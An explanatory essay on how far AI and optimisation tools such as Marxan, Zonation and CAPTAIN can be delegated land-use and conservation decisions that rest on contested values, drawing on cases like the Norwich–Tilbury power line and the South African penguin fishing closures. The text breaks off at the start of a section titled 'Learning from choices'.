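# Should AI make land-use and conservation decisions that rest on contested values?

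## What makes a land-use decision value-laden, and what can be delegated?

Land-use decisions are choices by public bodies about what may happen where, such as which fields a power line crosses, which town hall collects a suburb's taxes, and which stretch of sea stays closed to fishing boats. Conservation decisions are similar, because protecting a place usually means keeping some other use out of it. Planners have long used computers to draw maps and run forecasts, and they now also have artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists zoning analyses, summaries of public comments and policy recommendations among the texts these systems can write well enough to look, on the surface, like a professional's work.

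How much of a decision a public body can delegate to an AI tool depends on the questions it involves. Some are questions of fact, such as how many birds breed on an island or how much traffic a road will carry, and better measurement would help answer them. Others are questions of value, which remain even when everybody accepts the measurements, because people disagree about what matters or who should bear the burdens. A decision is value-laden when the facts alone cannot settle it. Most sizeable land-use decisions involve both kinds of question, and separating them takes some work.

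### A power line, a boundary and a bird

In the east of England, National Grid proposes a new high-voltage connection of about 184 km between Norwich and Tilbury, mostly on pylons. Great Britain's Electricity System Operator (ESO, 2024) explained the need in its *East Anglia Network Study*: the region's network can export around 4.2 gigawatts, and developers plan to connect between 12.3 and 16.1 gigawatts of new generation and undersea links by 2030. The dispute is about the route. According to Norfolk County Council's *County Councils remain united against Norwich to Tilbury onshore option*, the three counties on the line's path accept that the network needs reinforcing but object to the 520 pylons.

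Engineers can answer many of the questions about where to run a power line, including what each option would cost. The BBC's *Pylons 'cheapest option'* reported an estimate by the Institution of Engineering and Technology that underground cable costs on average about four and a half times as much as overhead line, and cable at sea up to eleven times as much. ESO compared ten designs, four of them from community representatives, on cost, deliverability, environmental impact and impact on local communities. It declined to name a best one because each design trades the interests of bill payers, host communities and the environment against one another. Running the cables offshore would spare Essex the pylons, but it would cost around £6bn and put more infrastructure in east Suffolk, according to the BBC's *No easy way to get offshore power to East Anglia, says report*. A site survey can't determine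 how much extra households across the country should pay so that villages on the route keep their view, or whether one county should take substations to spare another. Someone also has to choose the criteria. Until 2022 ESO assessed onshore reinforcements mainly on economic grounds, and the same cable through the same village could be rated differently once community impact became a separate criterion.

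Moving a municipal boundary, unlike routing a power line, partly settles whose votes will count in later decisions. In 2002 the government of Quebec merged the 28 municipalities on the Island of Montréal into one city, and in 2006, after local referendums, 15 of them became separate again. An analyst can estimate how a merger changes the cost of refuse collection, how many suburban residents commute to the centre, and how much tax revenue would move from one budget to another. Those estimates don't settle whether a wealthy suburb owes the region a share of its taxes, or whether the suburb's residents may refuse. The Montréal referendums took place suburb by suburb, and a single vote across the island could have gone the other way. Nobody can choose the electorate for a boundary decision without already taking a side between the residents and the region.

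The third case is about where to stop fishing. South Africa had about 52,000 breeding pairs of African penguins in 2004 and about 10,000 in 2022, according to the *Report of the International Review Panel* (Punt, Furness and colleagues, 2023). The government had asked the panel's six scientists to help end a deadlock over closing the waters around penguin colonies to boats that net sardine and anchovy, the penguins' food. In an earlier experiment, researchers and officials had alternately opened and closed the sea within 20 km of four island colonies to fishing. The panel judged from the results that closures probably slow the decline at the two best-studied islands, but only slightly.

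The costs were harder to estimate. The panel thought that the industry's model of lost catch probably overstated the loss, possibly by a lot. It also found that the Western Cape region's share of the loss came out at 17%, 33% or 49%, depending on which of three methods the analysts used, and it saw little evidence for preferring one. allAfrica's *Island closures are painted as an economic cost to the fishing industry* reports that the industry claims about 5,100 jobs and that consultants tied between 1,046 and 4,611 jobs to penguins. Both figures are totals, but closing some waters would neither end the fishery nor, by itself, save the penguins. The relevant numbers are the jobs that closures would add or remove, which are much less certain.

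All of that concerns facts, though messy ones. Even if the panel had settled every figure, somebody would still have to decide how many fishing jobs to risk to slow the penguins' decline by a given amount. Punt and colleagues wrote that the choice of closures depends on the relative weights that decision-makers place on the outcomes (a weight is the number that sets how much one criterion or group counts against another), and that recommending an outcome was outside their task. Barbara Creecy, then the minister, kept to the same division in her speech, published as the South African Government's *Forestry, Fisheries and Environment on measures protecting the African penguin*. She thanked the panel for its report and spoke separately of "my policy decisions".

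The minister's decision could still be criticized on factual grounds, even though she was free to weigh birds against jobs. The Mail & Guardian reported that conservation groups went to court, arguing that the closures she chose were irrational because they were not biologically meaningful. A closure meant to protect feeding grounds fails by her own standard if it misses them, whatever weight she gives to penguins.

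### Where Rittel and Webber's argument applies

In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) made the classic case against expecting calculation to settle value-laden decisions. They called planning problems "wicked", in a sense closer to "treacherous" than to "evil".

A planning problem has no definitive formulation. A chess problem is fully stated before the solver starts, but how a planner states a social problem depends on which remedies she has in mind, because each remedy involves different facts and different people. For example, if the problem is how to carry electricity from Norwich to Tilbury, the possible answers are routes for a power line. If the problem is how to get offshore wind power to consumers, the places where that power comes ashore are also open to question. The Electricity System Operator (ESO) had very limited power to move connection points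 that developers already held under contract, so a resident who asks why the power must land in East Anglia at all is raising a problem that a route study can't solve.

Rittel and Webber also claimed that answers to planning problems are better or worse, not true or false. People with different interests judge the same plan differently, and there is no neutral way to determine who is right. Planners also cannot experiment freely, they added, because each attempt has lasting effects on people's lives. They concluded that talk of "optimal solutions" makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first".

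Algorithms can do a good deal once somebody has fixed the goal, the list of options and the weights, because an optimum then exists and a computer may be the best way to find it. Those choices are made in the objective function, the formula an algorithm uses to determine which outcomes count as better and by how much. "Optimal" then means optimal by that formula, so people who reject the formula have no reason to accept a plan because it is optimal.

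The argument also does not apply to everything a planning office does. Checking a setback distance, the minimum gap a rule requires between a structure and, say, the nearest house, is what Rittel and Webber call a tame problem, because the question is complete, the answer is right or wrong, and repeating the check does no harm. Adding up the hectares of farmland inside a site and checking whether an application includes the required drawings are also tame problems. The British government plans to give households within 500 metres of new or upgraded pylons up to £2,500 off their electricity bills over ten years, according to Current±'s *National Grid and DESNZ advance grid infrastructure plans*. A program with a good map can list the eligible houses, but the government first made a value judgment in setting the limit at 500 metres, since somebody at 600 metres may see the same pylons.

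Forecasts sit a little apart. Nobody knows today how many penguins will breed in 2035, but the question has a true answer, and one forecast can turn out closer to it than another. That makes prediction a fair candidate for delegation even where it is difficult. (A tame question can still go to the wrong tool. Deng and colleagues found AI language systems persistently weak at interpreting the rules of a particular jurisdiction, so a map program is a safer choice for the setback check.)

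### Degrees of delegation

Engineers had to decide how much to delegate to machines long before planners did, in cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so that designers can automate each to a different extent. For planning, *AI-in-the-Loop Planning for Transportation Electrification* (2025) uses a coarser scale of assisted, augmented, automated and "autonomized" planning, with a warning that the types overlap. Dividing a land-use decision into six steps is more useful, because it shows where the value questions arise.

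| Degree | What the tool does | On a power line, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Gathers and displays measurements | Maps homes, woods and existing cables |
| Predicting effects | Estimates what each option would bring about | Forecasts cost and power flow for each design |
| Scoring options | Turns the predictions into marks or ranks | Marks each design for cost and community impact |
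| Recommending | Names one option as the best | Puts the offshore design first |
| Deciding by default | Settles the matter unless someone objects | Fixes the route if no objection arrives in time |
| Deciding outright | Settles the matter with no human review | Fixes the route |

The first two rows are mostly factual, but someone still has to choose what to measure. The economic model in the penguin case covered output and jobs but left out social effects that the panel considered important. Every row from scoring onwards requires a value judgement, because a score for "community impact" depends on a view of which impacts are bad and how bad they are. ESO stopped after the third row. Public bodies divide work among people in a similar way. NS Energy's *UK government grants consent for 2GW Sea Link subsea project* (2026) reports that examiners made recommendations on Sea Link, an undersea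 cable between Suffolk and Kent, and a minister made the decision.

Decision support means using a tool to inform a choice that a person or elected body makes and answers for. Delegation means letting the tool's output settle the matter, which can happen without anyone ordering it. If officials are free to reject a tool's recommendations but never do, the recommendations have in practice become decisions. In the Academy of Social Sciences' *AI in urban planning*, Ulrich Graute describes how planners might get used to a system's recommendations, so that it gradually gains influence over them and turns from a tool into something like a co-pilot. Parasuraman and colleagues made the general point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A tool's official classification is therefore a poor guide to how much influence it has in practice.

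The tools fall into four main families. Map overlay stacks layers such as flood zones, habitats and housing to show where they coincide. Optimisation searches a very large number of combinations for the one that scores best on a stated formula. One example is Marxan, which the penguin panel mentioned as a way to select closures within a limit on area or on cost to the industry. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high reward, such as where to place parks and roads on a simulated map. Large language models are AI systems trained on text to read and write prose, and planners use them to summarise, assess and draft.

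The type of tool does not determine how much of a decision is delegated to it. A simple map overlay settles the decision if a council rules out any parcel that touches the red layer, while a sophisticated model may only supply numbers. The Alan Turing Institute's *Geospatial AI for Land Use* (2024) describes DemoLand, a prototype the institute developed with planners in Newcastle. It estimates indicators such as air pollution and house prices, suggests land-use scenarios that would lead to outcomes the user wants, and answers questions through a chat window. In one test, a model using only satellite images accounted for about 71% of the variation in air pollution but only 30% of the variation in house prices; a model using conventional urban data accounted for 85% and 59%. Planners can check figures like these and decide how far to trust the estimates, but no comparable test exists for whether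 cleaner air should come before cheaper housing.

### Three positions

Some people would delegate widely, partly because human decisions are slow. The planning authorities received the Sea Link application in March 2025, the examiners reported in July 2026, and the developer aims to finish in 2031. Human decisions can also look inconsistent. When ministers approved the Green Hill solar farm, the loss of good farmland counted against it with "moderate negative weight", according to TLT's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 71* (2026). At Beacon Fen, another approved solar scheme, the same kind of loss carried "great negative weight", which the lawyer writing in Mondaq's *Infrastructure Planning Blog 65* (2026) had not seen before in a solar case. Officials are also open to capture, where they come to serve the industry or pressure group that lobbies them hardest. Supporters of delegation argue that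 a formula would be fast, treat like cases alike and would not be swayed by lobbying. *Towards Automated Urban Planning* (2023) already envisaged an AI planner that generates "optimal land-use configurations" from planning constraints and the input of human experts.

These complaints are fair, but each supports less delegation than it first appears to. Much of the time on Sea Link went into an examination that took evidence from residents and local authorities. Calculating the route faster would not shorten that examination unless the government also cut the hearing. The two farmland weights may reflect different facts, since Beacon Fen lies in a county where solar schemes were already taking a good deal of farmland. Delegation might not prevent capture, because lobbyists can target whoever sets the weights. Graute warns in a briefing that politicians may use AI as a political tool by building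 their biases into it.

A more common view is that tools should only support decisions. Deng and colleagues argue for "differential delegation", under which planners use AI for tasks such as literature review, scenario generation and preliminary policy analysis, but resolve conflicts between values themselves. First, when legitimate values conflict, no single objective function can determine the correct outcome. Second, a planning judgement gets its legitimacy (even the losers having reason to accept it) partly from the deliberation behind it, and a system that produces an output has not deliberated. The weakness of this position is that support can become delegation, so its defenders have to show that officials do depart from the tool's advice when they have reason to.

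Others distrust even AI that only supports decisions, because it can turn a political question into a technical one before any politician sees it. In the argument over the pylons, for example, the energy minister said that the engineers' cost comparison proved pylons to be "the best option for taxpayers", the BBC reported. The engineers had shown only which option costs least. Calling it best for taxpayers leaves out the people who will live beside it, many of whom also pay taxes, and the word "proved" makes their objection sound like a factual error. Mushkani (2026) shares much of this worry in *The urban right to AI*, arguing that when a city treats AI systems as neutral, market incentives, vendors' defaults and technical convenience shape what planners can see and act on.

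He does not conclude that cities should do without the systems. In his work with Montréal residents, structured discussion brought people closer together on some qualities of a street but left other disagreements unresolved. He wants cities to record those disagreements and work through them openly instead of averaging them away. Technical studies can also serve the weaker side in a dispute. According to the BBC, Suffolk County Council read ESO's comparison of the ten designs as evidence that the need for pylons could be reduced. The council could do so because ESO had published the alternatives and their costs.

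## Where do value choices enter the algorithm?

Conservation software is a good place to look for the value choices in an objective function, because its developers have published their formulas for decades. Most of it is used for systematic conservation planning, which means choosing sets of areas that together meet stated targets, usually at the lowest cost.

Scoring areas separately does not show how well they would protect species together. Justus and Wakil (2021), in *The algorithmic turn in conservation biology*, trace the solution to Jamie Kirkpatrick, a geographer who was ranking public land in Tasmania in 1979. He gave each area a score for the species it contained. Some of the top areas held almost the same species, while some areas with important species scored low, so protecting the top of the list would have covered some plants several times and left others out. Kirkpatrick instead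 picked the best area, recalculated the other scores as if its species were already safe, and repeated the process. Planners call this principle complementarity.

### Four parcels of land

An invented example shows what such a calculation does and what its user must supply. An agency wants to protect four species and can buy any of four parcels, all of which local households use for grazing.

| Parcel | Species present | Land price | Households that would lose grazing |
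|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 2 | 30 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 1 and 4 | 5 | 40 |

If the agency buys the parcels with the most species for the money, it buys B, then A and C, and spends 10 to cover all four species. Kirkpatrick's recalculation lowers the total to 7. Once the agency owns B, parcels A and C would each add one new species for 4, while D would add two for 5, so the agency buys D next. No cheaper set covers all four species (A and C together cost 8).

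Now suppose "cost" means the number of households that lose their grazing. B and D affect 70 households, and A and C only 20, so the best plan is now A and C. The species, prices and households are the same as before, and the agency has changed only which column it adds up.

If the agency has only 6 to spend, it can buy A and B, which protects species 1, 2 and 3, or B and C, which protects species 2, 3 and 4. Each pair costs 6 and takes grazing from 40 households, so the choice depends on whether species 1 or species 4 is worth more. If the agency thinks that species 1 and 4 are both worth far more than the other two, perhaps because they live nowhere else, it should buy D alone and protect only those two. A biologist can report how rare each species is, but someone must also decide how much rarity should count before the algorithm can break the tie.

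### Marxan and Zonation

Marxan, the program that the penguin panel mentioned, does this kind of calculation for thousands of parcels. Watts, Klein and colleagues (2021), in *Software for prioritizing conservation actions based on probabilistic information*, describe its objective as securing a specified amount of each species or habitat for the lowest cost. Marxan gives every possible plan a score, and a lower score is better:

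score = Σ cᵢxᵢ + b × L + Σ fⱼpⱼ

The first term adds up the cost c of each parcel i in the plan (x is 1 for a parcel inside the plan and 0 otherwise). In the second term, L is the total length of the plan's boundary and b is a weight that makes scattered plans score worse than compact ones. For each species j whose target the plan misses, the third term adds a penalty p multiplied by a factor f, which the user can set for each species.

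Marxan searches for a plan with a low score by making random changes, often a million or more. *Spatial planning model for optimizing conservation priorities for local community utilization*, a study of an Indonesian marine reserve, describes how the program accepts every change at first, then rejects more and more of those that raise the score. This method, called simulated annealing, helps the search avoid settling on the first decent plan.

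The formula adds a penalty for each species a plan leaves out, and the size of that penalty can change which plan is best. In a simplified version with no boundary term and the same penalty for every missed species, the best plan for the four parcels is to buy B and D if the penalty is above 2.5. If the penalty is between 1 and 2.5, the best plan is to buy only B, because the penalties for missing species 1 and 4 add up to less than the cost of D. Below 1, the best plan is to buy nothing.

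The boundary weight can also change the answer. Suppose the parcels are squares with sides of length 1, A and C share a side, and B and D each stand alone. If every species must be covered, a boundary weight above 0.5 makes A and C the best plan even when cost is measured by land price. Ecologists have good reasons to like compact reserves, since disturbance enters at the edges, but somebody has to decide how much extra money a compact reserve is worth.

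Analysts often treat these weights as technical settings. In *Integrating local ecological knowledge into systematic conservation planning for seahorse conservation*, analysts adjusted both weights by trial and error until the plans met their targets and stayed compact. That is reasonable if everyone accepts the targets, but it means the main value judgement about species is in the targets, and a reader who looks only at the penalty factors will miss it.

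Defining "cost" also involves a value choice. *Exact integer linear programming solvers outperform simulated annealing* used the assessed value of the land. *Conservation planning under uncertainty in urban development and vegetation dynamics* used area, so a hectare of car park would cost the same as a hectare of orchard. *Realising the potential of Natura 2000 to achieve EU conservation goals* gave every site in the European network a cost of 1 because it lacked consistent data on management costs. *MaxEnt and Marxan modeling to predict the potential habitat* used Marxan, which can also select land for conservation, to find places to plant coffee in Yunnan. It based each township's cost on how much of its land lay in nature reserves or was closed to coffee growing, so nature reserves counted as an obstacle to farming.

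Zonation, a program from the University of Helsinki, ranks land instead of searching for the cheapest set that meets the targets. It starts with the whole landscape and repeatedly removes the piece whose loss matters least, so the pieces that last longest rank highest. A simplified version might remove the most expensive parcel that can go without losing a species. It would remove D first and B next, leaving A and C at a price of 8, although B and D would have cost 7. In return, the agency gets an order of priority and can protect land in that order until its money runs out.

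Zonation's users still have to define "matters least". One standard rule adds up the losses across all species, which favours places where many species live. Another counts only the largest loss to any single species, so it can keep a species-poor hillside that one rare plant depends on.

### CAPTAIN and its reward

Marxan usually works from a single snapshot of the landscape, whereas CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence) uses reinforcement learning to plan for a landscape that keeps changing. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, trained it on simulated worlds in which species reproduce, spread and die while human disturbance increases and the climate changes. At each step, a small neural network (a formula with many adjustable numbers) converts survey data about each area into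 a probability of protecting it. The program protects an area and pays for it from a fixed budget, then the simulation continues. The program adds up the reward at the end. The training algorithm changes the network's numbers slightly at random, runs whole simulations with each variant, and moves the numbers towards the variants that received more reward.

CAPTAIN's developers choose what earns the algorithm a reward, and in their 2022 experiments that choice strongly affected the results. When rewarded for every species that survived, CAPTAIN protected on average 26% more species than random selection did. When rewarded for saving commercially valuable species, such as those with a high timber price, it reduced species losses by only 10.9% compared with random selection. When rewarded for the total area protected, it bought the cheapest land, protecting 27.6% more cells of the map than random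 selection but losing 13.6% more species. That last result should worry governments that have promised to protect 30% of their land, because a country could reach such a target while doing badly at protecting species, which most people think is the target's purpose.

Silvestro and colleagues then compared CAPTAIN with Marxan in 250 simulations. When both programs had to spend the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of the simulations, and its average improvement in species loss was 9.2%. When both could add one area at a time and CAPTAIN had a fresh survey at every step, it did better in 77.2% of them, with losses 18.5% lower on average.

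The team also tested both programs on real data, a map of 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar. The budget covered at most 10% of the island's 22,394 squares, and the target was to protect at least 10% of each species' range. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of its runs, and Marxan in no more than 2%.

The tests defined "better" narrowly. In the simulations it meant fewer extinctions within a budget, a goal the team had trained CAPTAIN to pursue in the same kind of simulated world. Marxan's standard task is to meet targets at the lowest cost, so the team had to add heavy penalties for overspending to keep it within a budget. In Madagascar, the main measure counted a plan as a failure if it missed the target for even one of 1,517 species. CAPTAIN also protected more of the typical species' range, a median of 22% against Marxan's 14%, but Marxan's formula gives no credit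 for exceeding a target. Marxan's search method, simulated annealing, is also a fairly weak benchmark, since exact solvers, which can prove that no better plan exists, outperform it on this type of problem. The results are still good evidence that CAPTAIN can find plans that Marxan misses. They don't show how those plans would affect the people who use the selected squares, because the team, like the earlier study that supplied the data, assumed that the cost of protecting a square was proportional to human disturbance there.

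A newer version of CAPTAIN plans the restoration of damaged land and has more than one goal. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, first released as a preprint in January 2025, give its reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × carbon + w₂ × biodiversity + w₃ × budget

The biodiversity part measures how much of each species' population lives on restored land and weights each species by its category on the Red List of threatened species. A species of Least Concern, the safest category, has a weight of 1. The weights for the next three categories are 8, 16 and 32, and a Critically Endangered species has a weight of 64.

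The team trained five versions with different weights on carbon and biodiversity. With no weight on biodiversity, carbon rose by 24% over the simulation and extinction risk fell for 30% of species, while with no weight on carbon, carbon rose by just over 11%. Even when biodiversity had a weight of only 0.1, against 0.4 for carbon, extinction risk fell for more than 70% of species, about as many as when carbon's weight was given to biodiversity too.

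All five versions gave the budget a weight of 0.5, but cost may have counted for much more or much less than half, because its influence also depends on a reference budget. The budget part of the reward is 1 minus spending divided by this reference budget, which the paper describes as "arbitrarily large". Saving 10 units of money raises the budget part by 0.1 if the reference budget is 100, but by only 0.01 if it is 1,000. Choosing the larger reference budget therefore makes money count a tenth as much, even if the weight stays the same.

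Other recent work adds further inputs. Horn, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying valuable forest habitats for conservation in north-western Germany*, report that the most endangered forest birds did about as well when the model accounted for income lost to conservation. Bütikofer, Silvestro and colleagues (2026), in *Future-proofing agrobiodiversity*, address species whose ranges shift with the climate. Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, propose learning part of the reward from local people's feedback.

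### What somebody has to decide first

Somebody has to decide what to map before any of these programs can run. *Data justice and biodiversity conservation* describes how satellites, drones and camera traps have made certain kinds of data available at scales that ground surveys could not reach. Satellite images can show tree cover but not a family's customary right to graze goats under the trees, and a program will treat the land as unused if nobody enters that right on the map. *Promoting equity in the use of algorithms* discusses a similar problem on the high seas, where a treaty calls for the traditional knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities as well as scientific information. Even mapping wildlife alone requires choosing what to measure, and Silvestro and colleagues cite a list of more than 570 ways to measure biodiversity.

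Setting targets for each species also involves value choices. The Madagascar study used a target of 10% of each tree's range, and the study of the European network used ten sites per species. Both are round numbers. A tenth of the range may be enough for a common tree but far too little for one that grows on a single ridge, so an equal percentage does not give species an equal chance of survival.

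The largest disagreements are probably hidden in the choice of whose costs to count. When the CAPTAIN team applied the restoration model to Brazil's Atlantic Forest, it had no full map of costs, so it averaged travel time to the nearest city, elevation and the dollar value of crops. Crop value is a sensible measure of what the economy would lose, but a poor household may live entirely from a plot whose harvest is worth very little, and a formula based on dollars makes that plot look cheap to restore. The team also chose a cutoff for the simulations, excluding the 5% of cells with the highest costs to represent places where restoration would mean moving settlements or infrastructure.

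Xu, Rolf and Beery (2023), in *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, call for ecologists, conservation decision-makers and AI researchers to develop such tools together. Those groups know most of what the models need, but the cost column describes losses to people who would give up grazing or crops, and those people know best what the losses would mean to them.

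The choice of baseline is easier to overlook. CAPTAIN's carbon reward compares the carbon gained with the amount missing relative to a landscape without human disturbance, so a village's fields count as a deficit to repair. Planners also have to decide whether to keep existing reserves. Justus and Wakil report an analysis of western New South Wales, where a network with at least one example of each of 128 land types needed 7,980 km² if planners started from nothing and 11,503 km² if they kept the 13 existing reserves.

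The time horizon matters because the benefits arrive at different times. In the CAPTAIN simulations, which ran for 30 steps, carbon increased almost linearly, while species recovered only as they recolonised restored land. A shorter run would count less of the recovery of plants that spread slowly.

### How much evidence is enough?

The remaining choice is how much error to tolerate. Suppose a habitat model gives a 30% probability that species 1 lives in parcel A. If the agency closes the parcel to grazing and the species isn't there, ten households lose their pasture for nothing. If it leaves the parcel open and the species is there, the species may disappear.

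Suppose an agency thinks a miss (leaving open a parcel that needs closing) is nine times as bad as a false alarm (closing one that doesn't). It should close the parcel whenever the probability that closure is needed exceeds 10%. An agency that thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should close it only above 50%. The threshold is F / (F + M), where F is the harm of a false alarm and M is the harm of a miss. So if both agencies put the probability at 30%, then by their own values the first should close the parcel and the second should leave it open.

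In 1953, Richard Rudner gave a classic version of what philosophers call the argument from inductive risk. Scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, he argued, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey answered a few years later that scientists need not accept a hypothesis at all. They can report its probability and leave the threshold to whoever makes the decision.

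Jeffrey's advice is good but limited, and software can follow some of it. Watts and colleagues describe a version of Marxan that uses the probability that a species is present or that a site will lose it. But modellers apply many smaller thresholds before a planner sees any probability.

For example, the Atlantic Forest study started with records of 4,948 woody plant species. It dropped 212 that had fewer than three records each, and then another 851 whose habitat models were not accurate enough, which left 3,885. Thresholds like these are normal practice, and keeping a badly modelled species could send money to land where it doesn't grow. But a species that is dropped has no influence on which land the program selects. Some plants have few records because few botanists have looked for them, and others because they are rare. The filter may therefore exclude some of the rarest plants in the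 forest, even though the reward gives a Critically Endangered species a weight of 64.

An analyst can check whether such a threshold matters by running the program again with a looser one. If the program selects the same land, nobody needs to argue about the threshold. If the selection changes, the threshold was partly a choice about which mistake to risk, and the analyst should tell the people responsible for the decision.

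Waiting for better data is also a choice that can cause harm. In the 2022 CAPTAIN simulations, repeated surveys with the sort of errors volunteers make led to 24.9% more species being protected than under random selection. Repeated surveys with full counts did only slightly better, at 26%, and a single perfect survey at the start did worse, at 20%. The species were simulated, but the result gives reason to doubt that it is safest to do nothing until the data are complete.

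### Are the algorithms progress?

Justus and Wakil think these algorithms are plainly scientific progress, and they have a strong case. In the 1970s, prominent American ecologists used a theory about islands to design reserves. The theory predicts that larger and less isolated islands hold more species, and its supporters inferred that one large reserve is better than several small ones of the same total area. Data from many habitats did not support this as a general rule. Governments had often protected land that nobody could farm or mine. The algorithms replaced the theory's general rules with data about particular places and let scientists measure how poorly the existing reserves represented wildlife.

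Stefan Linquist, a philosopher of biology, objected that the algorithms lack a basis in ecological theory and have arguably not advanced the field. Justus and Wakil reply that complementarity is a matter of logic, like the formula for an average, rather than a claim about nature. People can use it to work out how to cover the most species with limited resources. They add that conservation biology is an ethically driven science whose purpose is to protect biodiversity, so a method that serves that purpose is progress even if it reveals no new law of nature.

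They seem right on that point. It takes no ecological theory to see that parcels B and D cover every species for less than B, A and C do. But the argument takes the goal as given. Justus and Wakil describe the algorithms as testing "if-then statements": if these are the targets, the costs and the data, then these are the areas to protect. The value choices are all made in setting the "if" conditions. When Justus and Wakil say that the old reserves in New South Wales "wasted" money, they add in a footnote that they mean waste relative to representing biodiversity in the smallest area, and that protected land may serve other values. A family that has camped in one of those reserves for thirty years, for example, may value it for reasons other than biodiversity.

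In Justus and Wakil's best practical example, Tasmanian policymakers acted on all seven of Kirkpatrick's recommendations for new reserves. Justus and Wakil call this an unprecedented success. Kirkpatrick attributed it partly to the forestry side's desire "to appear scientific", and his plan was also less of an economic threat than what other conservation groups were asking for. The episode shows that a clear method can win agreement, but it is weaker evidence that the agreement was a good one, since officials may have liked the plan because it cost them little. Justus and Wakil reject the island theory as a guide to designing reserves, but they count it among the theory's benefits that conservationists could use it to make their recommendations seem objective in disputes with developers. An algorithm can make its user's targets seem objective in the same way, and people may then fail to question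 the targets because the calculation itself is correct.

The algorithms are very good at making values explicit. When a table gives Critically Endangered species a weight of 64, anyone can object to the number and run the program again with 10, which they can't do when an official relies on experience and intuition. But printing a number doesn't justify it. Silvestro and colleagues point out that several other measures of conservation priority also give more weight to species at greater risk. That supports weights that rise with risk, but not 64 in particular, or an eightfold step from the safest category to the next and only a doubling after that. They also say that combining several objectives generates "socially optimal" solutions. That would be true in a society that accepted the weights, but no one had asked the public whether it accepted them.

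Explicit weights can be useful even before anyone has justified them, because they show which disagreements affect the decision. Suppose one official wants to give biodiversity a weight of 0.1 and another wants 0.4. In the restoration simulations, the plans produced with these weights reduced extinction risk for roughly the same number of species, and the plan with the lower weight captured more carbon. If the simulations are roughly right, the officials could probably agree on a plan even if they never agree about what a species is worth.

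## Can the right weights be measured instead of chosen?

Nobody has yet justified giving a Critically Endangered species a weight of 64, and an obvious remedy is to ask the public what the weight should be. Economists and decision analysts have long had methods for turning people's answers into weights, and AI researchers have added another. If one of these methods could find the right weights, a public body could measure them instead of choosing them, and could delegate that work along with the traffic forecasts.

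### Willingness to pay

Contingent valuation is a way to put a price on things that nobody sells. Researchers ask a sample of people how much they would pay for a change, such as burying a power line that would otherwise cross a valley. If the average household offers £20 and a million households care about the valley, burying the line is worth £20m, which planners can compare with the price of the cable. Cost-benefit analysis adds up such values for everything a project affects. The Roskill Commission used cost-benefit analysis around 1970 to compare sites for a third London airport.

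Contingent valuation assumes that people already have a value in mind, and cost-benefit analysis then counts a pound equally whoever offers it. This favours the rich, because a household with a large income can offer more for the same view. Lami and Moroni (2026), in *Urban decision-making is not so much a matter of intelligence*, call indifference to who gains and who loses the main ethical criticism of cost-benefit analysis. Researchers also have to choose which question to ask. A fisher asked what he would pay to keep his fishing ground can't offer more than he has, but if he is asked what he would accept to give it up, he can name any sum or refuse. To choose between the two questions, researchers have to judge who has a right to the fishing ground.

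There is also good reason to doubt that people have a stable value in mind. Lami and Moroni review studies in which answers drifted towards whatever figure people had just seen, changed with the framing of the question, or hardly changed with the amount of the good on offer. Most damagingly, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued in 1992 that people can value a landmark much more highly when they assess it alone than when they assess it as part of a package of public goods. Some of that difference makes sense, since someone who has already paid for nine landmarks has less money left for the tenth. But a planner needs one figure, and no accepted principle determines how large the package should be. Kahneman and Knetsch thought this criticism "could be fatal" to the method.

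AI could improve the surveys. Lami and Moroni cite work in which large language models adjust the wording of questions to reduce these biases, and they suggest comparing what people say they would do with data on what they actually do. Both would make the answers more reliable, but someone would still have to decide whether to ask about the valley alone or together with every other valley in the county. Hausmann, Toivonen and Cortés-Capano (2026), in *A reflexive artificial intelligence governance for transformative change in sustainability*, make the stronger claim that valuation techniques shape policy priorities as well as representing them. If they are right, some of the value people report did not exist until they were surveyed, and a better survey would not uncover a more accurate number.

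### Weights in multi-criteria analysis

In multi-criteria analysis, analysts score each option on several criteria instead of converting everything to money, then combine the scores by weights or another stated rule. They usually get the weights by questioning officials, experts or residents, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

Suppose the possible routes for a power line cost £100m to £200m and pass near 50 to 500 homes. An analyst using swing weights asks an official to imagine a route that costs £200m and passes near 500 homes, and then to say how much she would value a swing to £100m and how much she would value a swing to 50 homes. If she values the two swings equally, cost and homes each get a weight of 0.5. Her answer implies that sparing 450 homes is worth £100m, or about £222,000 a home.

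Now an engineer adds a route that costs £400m. If the official keeps her weights at 0.5, they now imply that sparing 450 homes is worth £300m, or about £667,000 a home, although she hasn't changed her mind. To keep her original view, she would have to raise the weight on cost to 0.75. "How important is cost?" is therefore a poor question, because a weight has a definite meaning only in relation to the range of options being compared. Somebody who answers in general terms may commit herself to a price per home that she would reject if she saw it.

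Pairwise comparison asks people how many times more important one criterion is than another. An official might answer that cost matters twice as much as landscape, and landscape three times as much as farmland. Cost should then matter six times as much as farmland, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But people's answers are often inconsistent. If the official says cost matters only four times as much as farmland, a standard averaging method gives weights of about 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12, which match none of her three answers exactly. Lami and Moroni quote the economist Herbert Simon, who pointed to a large body of evidence that human choices are not as consistent as they would be if they followed a single underlying scale of value.

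Adding weighted scores also assumes that a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for any loss on another, which no questionnaire tests. Most people would probably accept this for cost and journey times, but many would say that no gain could make up for the loss of a graveyard.

### Learning from choices

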